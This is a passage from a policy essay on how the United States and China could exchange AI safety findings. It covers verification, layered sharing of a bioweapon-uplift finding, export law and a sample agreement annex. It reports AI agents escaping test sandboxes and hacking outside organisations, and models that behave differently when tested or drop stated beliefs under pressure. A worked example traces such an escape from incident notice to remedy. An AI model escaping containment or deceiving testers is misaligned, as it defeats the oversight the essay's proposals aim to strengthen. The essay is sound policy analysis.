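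Both positions favour protocols and regard tests of dangerous abilities as sensitive. Two of Bucknall's co-authors worked at RAND, so the disagreement is not between institutions. The main difference concerns verification, which the commentary does not discuss. Its main arguments fit verification poorly, because a procedure that confirms how many chips a developer used does not train models, teach hacking or suggest a better design. In July 2025, RAND researchers themselves published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which sets out six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and deployment.

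The seatbelt objection applies to good risk management as much as to good engineering, as RAND partly concedes, so it does not help to choose between the options. It is an argument against making a rival's AI more dependable by any means. Whether greater dependability would be bad depends on how much faster the rival would go as a result, and RAND offers no evidence on that.

RAND's argument about the first step is stronger. Talks on incident reporting can begin without anyone sharing laboratory notes, and the American and Chinese governments took roughly that approach in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that the two countries need a habit of talking. But Jeffrey Ding found that the transfer of complex nuclear safety technology depended on trust built by engineers working together, and talks between governance experts do not build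 that kind of trust. An agreed red line for AI could also lead to a dispute like the one over the 1974 limit on nuclear tests if each country measured it differently.

These arguments support starting with protocols and incident reporting, as RAND advises, and adding verification research, as Bucknall and colleagues propose. The case for a blanket rule against technical work is weaker, because "technical" covers both methods for counting chips and instructions for getting a model to design malware.

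### Does open publication already share most of it?

Caution about sharing could matter even though researchers publish so much. RAND argues that even if Chinese researchers will discover most of the same things anyway, a lead of a few months could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. The lead is roughly that size. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts models whose weights anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. RAND's argument is stronger for an insight into model design, which could save a competitor months, than for a finding that a model flatters its users, which does not bring anyone closer to the frontier.

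Safety methods do spread between China and the United States without an agreement. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports risk tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, ran on models including American ones. One of Anthropic's models gave accurate answers 86% of the time but scored only 69% for honesty, because it often contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. American developers could read these results as easily as Chinese ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the laboratory's risk evaluations had moved closer to American and British ones and used shared methods.

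The Singapore document makes the strongest case for sharing. Its contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it states that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often does the parties little or no harm. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, though they are less optimistic. Its priorities include harder tests of hacking ability and studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, both in the area that Bucknall and colleagues found most awkward. It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and agreeing that a test is needed is much easier than sharing one.

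Developers rarely publish dangerous test questions, the best methods of bypassing their own safeguards, or full results for models they have not released. Another government would most want this information in an emergency. Open publication weakens the case for restricting general methods, but it does little to settle the dispute over unpublished material.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on unofficial dialogues, distinguishes two kinds of leak, either of which can happen without the other. Proliferation spreads knowledge of how to build systems with more dangerous abilities, while "unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals how advanced a country's systems already are. IAPS's online summary of the brief, also titled *Topics for Track IIs*, lists subjects that are unlikely to cause either. They include methods for detecting when an AI system is behaving abnormally,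 methods for keeping several systems safe when they interact, and technical details of tests for abilities that would help an AI escape human oversight. Guest and Williams therefore do not treat all evaluations as off limits.

### One finding, five layers

In biology, the wish to cooperate conflicts with the fear of leaks. Ahead of the September 2026 summit, Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, asked 13 people to rate twelve topics for official talks by feasibility and value. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six took part in unofficial AI dialogues. The risk that models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons came near the top, along with biosecurity controls on models. The former officials thought only nuclear risk and using AI to repair open-source software had a better than even chance of progress. The panel was small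 and came from Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, but Bucknall and colleagues rate the weapons risk it favoured among the most sensitive subjects to test together.

It is easier to share a safety finding without passing on capability if the finding can be separated into parts. Suppose an American institute discovers that a new model gives untrained people dangerous help with a biological weapon.

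The **headline result** is that this model crosses a line. It contains no biology, so the danger of proliferation is close to nil, but it does disclose capability. If the model is already on sale, a rival could have found this out alone. If it is unreleased, the rival learns that an American company has reached this level, and perhaps that the level is reachable at all. How much the result discloses also depends on its wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of volunteers passed a set of tasks with a search engine and 50% passed with the model. Reporting both figures would show the rival how strong the effect is, while reporting only that it exceeded an agreed threshold would reveal much less.

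The **test procedure** describes how the institute reached that result. Researchers might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, set both the same written tasks, and have experts mark the answers without knowing which group wrote them. Researchers already publish studies of this kind, and the design would work equally well for a harmless subject. A rival that received the procedure would gain a way to check its own models and almost nothing else. Work on a shared evaluation method could begin most easily with this layer.

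Sharing the test questions could pass on capability. A well-made set, with its marking scheme, shows which steps specialists consider hardest and what a correct answer looks like. A hostile reader could study from it, and a developer could train a model on it, either to acquire the skill or to learn to hide it. Even an honest recipient would spoil the test if the questions got into training data. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private while a model takes the test. The rival would then get a score for its own model without seeing the questions, but it would have to trust that the questions were good.

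The **elicitation method** may consist partly of general tricks that improve a model at many tasks, which makes it the layer most likely to pass on capability. Other parts may be ways around the safeguards, which would work against the American company's customers the same day. Yet without this layer the two countries' results may not be comparable, as the American and British attacks on an AI agent showed. A Chinese team that tried less hard could run the same procedure on a dangerous model and pass it as safe. The institute could keep its techniques to itself but disclose how much effort it had made, such as the number of expert hours and whether it had retrained the model. That would at least warn the Chinese team that a quick test is weak evidence of safety.

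The **remedy** is whatever reduced the danger, and sharing it often benefits the sender as much as the recipient. Terrorists can download an open model from any country, so Americans have reason to want Chinese developers to remove weapons knowledge before release. The Singapore document gives priority to shared filters that keep such material out of training data, methods of removing it from finished models in ways that are hard to reverse, and wider screening of DNA orders. Describing the approach and how well it worked passes on little capability. Sharing the working filter passes on more, because software that recognises dangerous text can also search for it. Details of how a safeguard operates can also show an attacker how to avoid it. Finally, a remedy that works removes one reason to hold a model back, so it may bring forward the release of a more capable Chinese model, which is an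 example of RAND's seatbelt objection.

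## What design would let safety findings cross a border?

By sorting a finding into parts, an institute can see what it could safely send to a rival. An agreement is still needed to stop anxious lawyers from blocking the harmless parts and careless scientists from passing on the dangerous ones, and it has to work between governments that distrust each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman describes the unofficial AI talks that Brookings and Tsinghua have run for seven years as taking place "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Earlier agreements between rivals tried most of the features that might work under those conditions, and each feature had a drawback.

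### Settling what people may discuss

The 2024 US-China science agreement excludes whole technologies, including AI, so it probably doesn't cover reports on how AI models fail. Drafters could instead list what may be shared, such as incident notices, test procedures, scores and descriptions of fixes. An official clearing a document would then only have to check whether its type is on the list, which is easier than judging whether it helps the other country's AI industry.

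Apollo-Soyuz roughly followed an agreed list of what the two sides would share. The list left out rockets, so when a Soviet rocket failed, the Americans could hardly check the explanation. A list for AI would also go out of date much faster than one for docking, so the two sides would have to revise it every few months.

Both sides also need a joint glossary, as the American and Chinese weapons laboratories found in the 1990s. Their terms probably differ more in AI. 玉渊谭天's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, compares two classifications of AI risk. A Chinese standards committee uses three classes: risks inside the technology, risks in its use and wider consequences, while a list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has seven. According to the commentary, Americans worry most about catastrophe and the Chinese about harm in everyday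 use, so "major risk" means different things to them. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the first official session to cover basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Definitions also decide who has to report what. According to 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the two governments disagree about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and China does not want the Americans to set the threshold alone. Arguing over abstract wording could take years. It might be quicker for each side to write down separately which of the same 20 public incidents deserved an alert, then discuss only the ones they disagree on.

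A steering committee can clear subjects in advance, as one did under the 1994 warhead safety agreement with Russia, but it can also block work. Washington's close supervision of the smaller programme with China narrowed the work without protecting it from the Cox committee. A steering committee would do less damage if it approved broad subjects once a year and did not review individual exchanges.

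### Finding people who can do the work

People who meet the same counterparts year after year begin to mention problems they would never put in a document. Such contact helps explain why US-Soviet fusion visits recovered from the 1980 freeze while the newer reactor-safety programme did not.

Neither government has an obvious group of this kind for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who can test a model are not the ones with the authority to make decisions. CAISI, the American testing body, relies on voluntary agreements with companies and has no power over model releases. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

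China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does no testing itself, though members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory run tests. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations.

An agreement could require each side to appoint career staff for fixed terms, which would prevent some of this turnover. But intelligence services would then have a stable set of people to study and recruit.

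### Comparing results

An institute can share its findings without revealing its methods. The AI equivalent of a warhead information barrier would be a statement that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, leaving out the test questions and prompting techniques. The recipient would have to trust that statement, along with any figure for how many hours the testers spent.

A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability, because published thresholds might reveal something about American cyber operations. An American institute could not tell a Chinese partner the classified threshold, so the two would need a separate, public one.

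Rival states can better resolve doubts about each other's methods by testing the same object. Their teams could both test a downloadable AI model, as the US-Soviet plan of 1990 used reactor steel. A neutral institute, perhaps Singapore's, could also train a small model with a hidden fault and see whether both teams find it, much as the World Health Organization sends test samples to influenza laboratories. These exercises show whether two teams get matching results, but not whether either team reports honestly on a model it keeps secret.

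Most rivals also want to receive as much as they give. Requiring equal exchange reassures people, but it can stop useful exchanges, as it sometimes did during Apollo-Soyuz. It also raises the question of what happens when one side does not deliver. When the Wuhan institute did not hand over its notebooks, the main American sanction was to end its funding, which did not get them released.

A penalty smaller than ending the agreement might be more credible. If one institute is late with a result, the other could hold back one result of the same kind until the late one arrives, while all other exchanges continue. This cannot force a government to disclose something embarrassing, but it does give the injured side a way to respond.

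### Warning the other side, and telling the public

Warnings matter most when relations are worst, so putting them in an agreement that either government can suspend as a whole makes little sense. Drafters could give the warning channel a separate document with its own term, staff it with duty officers instead of ministers, and require a monthly test message. The exchange of orbital data at Mars suggests that a narrow channel can work under a near-total ban on cooperation. The failed calls of 1999 and 2023 show that such a channel can also fail, which would do less harm if it were built for notices that need no reply.

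The channel may also have to carry news of mistakes that were not caused by an escaped agent. 虎嗅网 relays a CNN report that American special operations analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst caught the error. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter. If troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have needed to explain itself within minutes, and a line between finance officials is not the obvious channel for that.

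Joint work also needs a rule on publication. A review clause would give each side a few weeks before a paper appears to point out details that would help an attacker. The Microsoft researchers who found a weakness in DNA screening did something similar with suppliers. But review could become a veto, which would conflict with the American practice of publishing research and could also create legal problems.

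### What export law leaves open

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technology to China, or explaining it to a Chinese visitor in California, can require a licence. But the regulations generally don't cover unclassified information that anyone can get from a journal, a website or an open conference. The same goes for a manuscript that a scientist sends to a foreign co-author or reviewer with the aim of publishing it. The regulations also don't cover fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

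An American institute can publish a safety finding for Chinese institutes to read, including those on the Entity List. But if it let a Chinese partner forbid publication, the work would no longer count as fundamental research while the restriction lasted. A review clause should therefore let the authors decide whether to publish.

The exclusion does not cover what an exchange would most need to carry, such as private reports, secret test questions and results on unreleased models. Many of these might need no licence, because no specific control applies to them, but somebody would have to check the content and the recipient each time. One exception would help an incident channel. The controls on technology for making hacking software do not apply to reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or to sharing information needed to respond to a cyber incident.

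The freedom to publish findings about a model also does not give anyone access to it. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos. It has since lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

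China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

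Under this draft, Chinese laboratories could still publish safety papers, and Americans could still test Chinese models that are already available. The rules for unpublished results are less clear. If a Chinese institute told CAISI how a listed agent had failed, that might count as exporting technology or only as describing it, and a cautious official would probably ask for a licence. The two governments could remove the doubt by agreeing on a list of what can be shared and licensing everything on it in advance.

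### Where the proposals disagree

People who want the US-China channel to succeed disagree about what it is for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues like AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much. They propose that the two countries regularly exchange practices, with neither side's actions depending on the other's, and perhaps add red lines later.

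At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said technical exchanges could improve safety without binding restraints. He suggested starting with loss of control and with systems that behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the same event whether arms control was a suitable framework. "The short answer is no," he replied, citing different views of the risks and a lack of data, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

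The dispute over the 1974 nuclear test limit supports MacCarthy and Schonander. But they don't address a weakness that their exchange would share with the 1979 science agreement. A government could honour either one without sharing any safety findings. The sealed results and graded penalties described above would oblige the institutes to exchange data without limiting what anyone may build.

There is a similar argument about incidents. 玉渊谭天 calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should follow if a side fails to report. Two Tsinghua scholars ask for slightly less in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao wants named departments and clarity about which incidents need notice, and Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing",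 in which each side offers limited information, some of it already public, and builds from there. This could begin at once, while officials argue over thresholds. Penalties for not reporting seem unrealistic for now, since neither government would let the other judge what it had failed to disclose.

Accounts also differ on why the 2024 Geneva talks led nowhere, which affects who should attend next time. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the failure to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society describes the American delegation as generalists too, and says neither side brought institutions with technical capacity and authority. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries did take part, in supporting roles. Together, these accounts suggest that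 delegations should pair senior officials with people who test models. Asia Society expects an arrangement with technical channels under political oversight to take at least a year or two.

There is more agreement on keeping chip export controls out of the safety talks. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, supports this, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. The American side left the controls out in New York, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Chinese experts find the separation harder to accept. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway. This is only weak reassurance, because presidents can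 meet during a dispute more easily than engineers who need visas and permission. Xiao's suggestion of meeting online or in third countries would help the engineers.

Access to models may be the most difficult subject. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a meaningful assessment, but that Washington can easily interpret a request for access as a request for sensitive technology. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep model access off the agenda. They would also stop American officials from using the talks to press China to give up open-source models.

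There is also no agreement on which topic to start with. Asia Society favours nuclear and biological misuse over hacking, which it considers too sensitive after Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. It notes that American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Those laboratories have the skill to do this work, but secrecy would prevent them from sharing most of their results abroad. Xiao would start with both cyber and biological misuse by non-state groups, and suggests that child protection and jobs might be the easiest topics for showing goodwill. Those topics are easy partly because they have little to do with dangerous failures.

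### An outline annex

The following outline is an illustration with invented numbers, and neither government has proposed it. Because the science agreement excludes AI, the two sides would attach the annex to a memorandum under their AI dialogue. CAISI would be the American party, and China would have to designate a body that tests models, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

1. Permitted items. The institutes may exchange incident notices, test procedures, results and descriptions of remedies. Model weights, training methods, working attacks and secret test questions stay at home.
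2. Terms. A Chinese-English glossary gives past incidents as examples under each entry.
3. People. Each institute appoints six career specialists for three years, who meet quarterly, online or in a third country.
4. Clearance. A committee of officials and testers approves subjects once a year and revises the list of permitted items every six months. Each government issues any licences in advance.
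5. Results. A report gives the procedure, the number of runs and failures, and the hours spent. For an unreleased model, it states only whether the model crossed an agreed line, once per model.
6. Common tests. Twice a year both institutes run the same procedure on an American and a Chinese downloadable model, and on a model in which a neutral institute has hidden a fault.
7. Sealed exchange. Each institute registers a test before starting it, locks its results, and opens them on the same day as the other.
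8. Default. After 30 days' delay, the waiting institute may hold back one result of the same kind.
9. Warnings. Duty officers send notice within 24 hours when an AI system acts against outside networks without authority. They also exchange a test message every month. This article continues if either government suspends the others, and a notice is not an admission of legal fault.
10. Publication. Each institute has 30 days to comment on the other's draft, and the authors decide.

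Article 5 allows one answer per model because repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret figure, as they can with a warhead.

### One containment failure, from notice to remedy

A sandbox is a closed environment in which developers test an AI agent without letting it reach the outside world. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several failures from the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the bounds of their tests. The United States and China therefore both have the problem, and neither gains much if the other fails to solve it. Preventing these failures is a good first subject for sharing research, and close to the one Sheehan suggested.

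Suppose CAISI finds in testing that agents often escape from a widely used type of sandbox when given a task they cannot finish inside it. If an agent has reached an outside network, the duty officer sends a notice under article 9. Otherwise the finding waits for the next quarterly meeting.

The specialists first separate the finding from the software flaw that the agent used. The flaw could be used to break into other people's computers, so article 1 keeps it out of the exchange, and CAISI reports it to the software's maker. A Chinese institute would have to do the same, since Chinese rules from 2021 forbid passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The two institutes can discuss the flaw once the maker has fixed it.

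Next, both institutes test the same downloadable models in the same sandbox, with 200 runs each. To lock its results, each institute adds a long random number to its results file, runs the file through a program that produces a short code, and sends only the code. Changing the file would change the code, and nobody can work out the file from the code. Without the random number, a partner could compute the code for every possible count of escapes, from 0 to 200, and see which one matched.

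When the two teams open the files, the Americans have recorded 24 escapes and the Chinese 8. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons. The effort reports show that the gap arose because the Americans let each agent work for eight hours, while the Chinese stopped after one. The teams repeat the test with the same time limit and get similar figures, so each now has a procedure it can run alone. Each then tries a remedy, such as cutting the sandbox's network connection and watching whether the agent tries to restore it, and they publish the procedure and the results after 30 days.

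An institute could do all this honestly and still lie about an unreleased model, because the hidden-fault model would expose carelessness but not dishonesty. American testers could check most claims about a Chinese model once its developer let people download it, but Chinese testers could not do the same with closed American models. China would have reason to complain that the annex lets only one side check.

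**Selective reporting.** Article 7 makes it harder to hide a bad result. If an institute registers 20 tests and falsely reports "nothing found" for 4 of them, a partner allowed to pick 5 at random and see the full records has a 72% chance of picking at least one of the 4. But the partner can't pick a test that was never registered. Officials, rather than scientists, may also decide what gets reported. Asia Society cites a report that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations. A similar order would put the American side in default within weeks.

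The shared sandbox could be used for spying because it is software from a rival, and suspicion already runs high. Xiao notes that a Chinese government database reported a back door in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Each institute should build the sandbox from public source code and run it on machines that hold nothing else of value. Conversations are harder to protect, because a specialist who explains why one sandbox failed may reveal how American companies contain their best models, and some of the other side's delegates may report to an intelligence service. The annex can limit what those delegates hear, but neither side can control whom the other sends.

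A political freeze, set off by new sanctions or a spying scandal, would probably stop the meetings first and the common tests soon after. The signs in late 2026 are mixed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the latest chip curbs and shifting politics in Washington to test the détente, while AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. After a freeze, each institute could still run the test procedure and publish the results. The warning channel needs no travel or new approval, though either government could order its duty officers not to use it. If that happened, a missed monthly test message would at least show the other side that the channel had stopped working before it needed to send a real warning.
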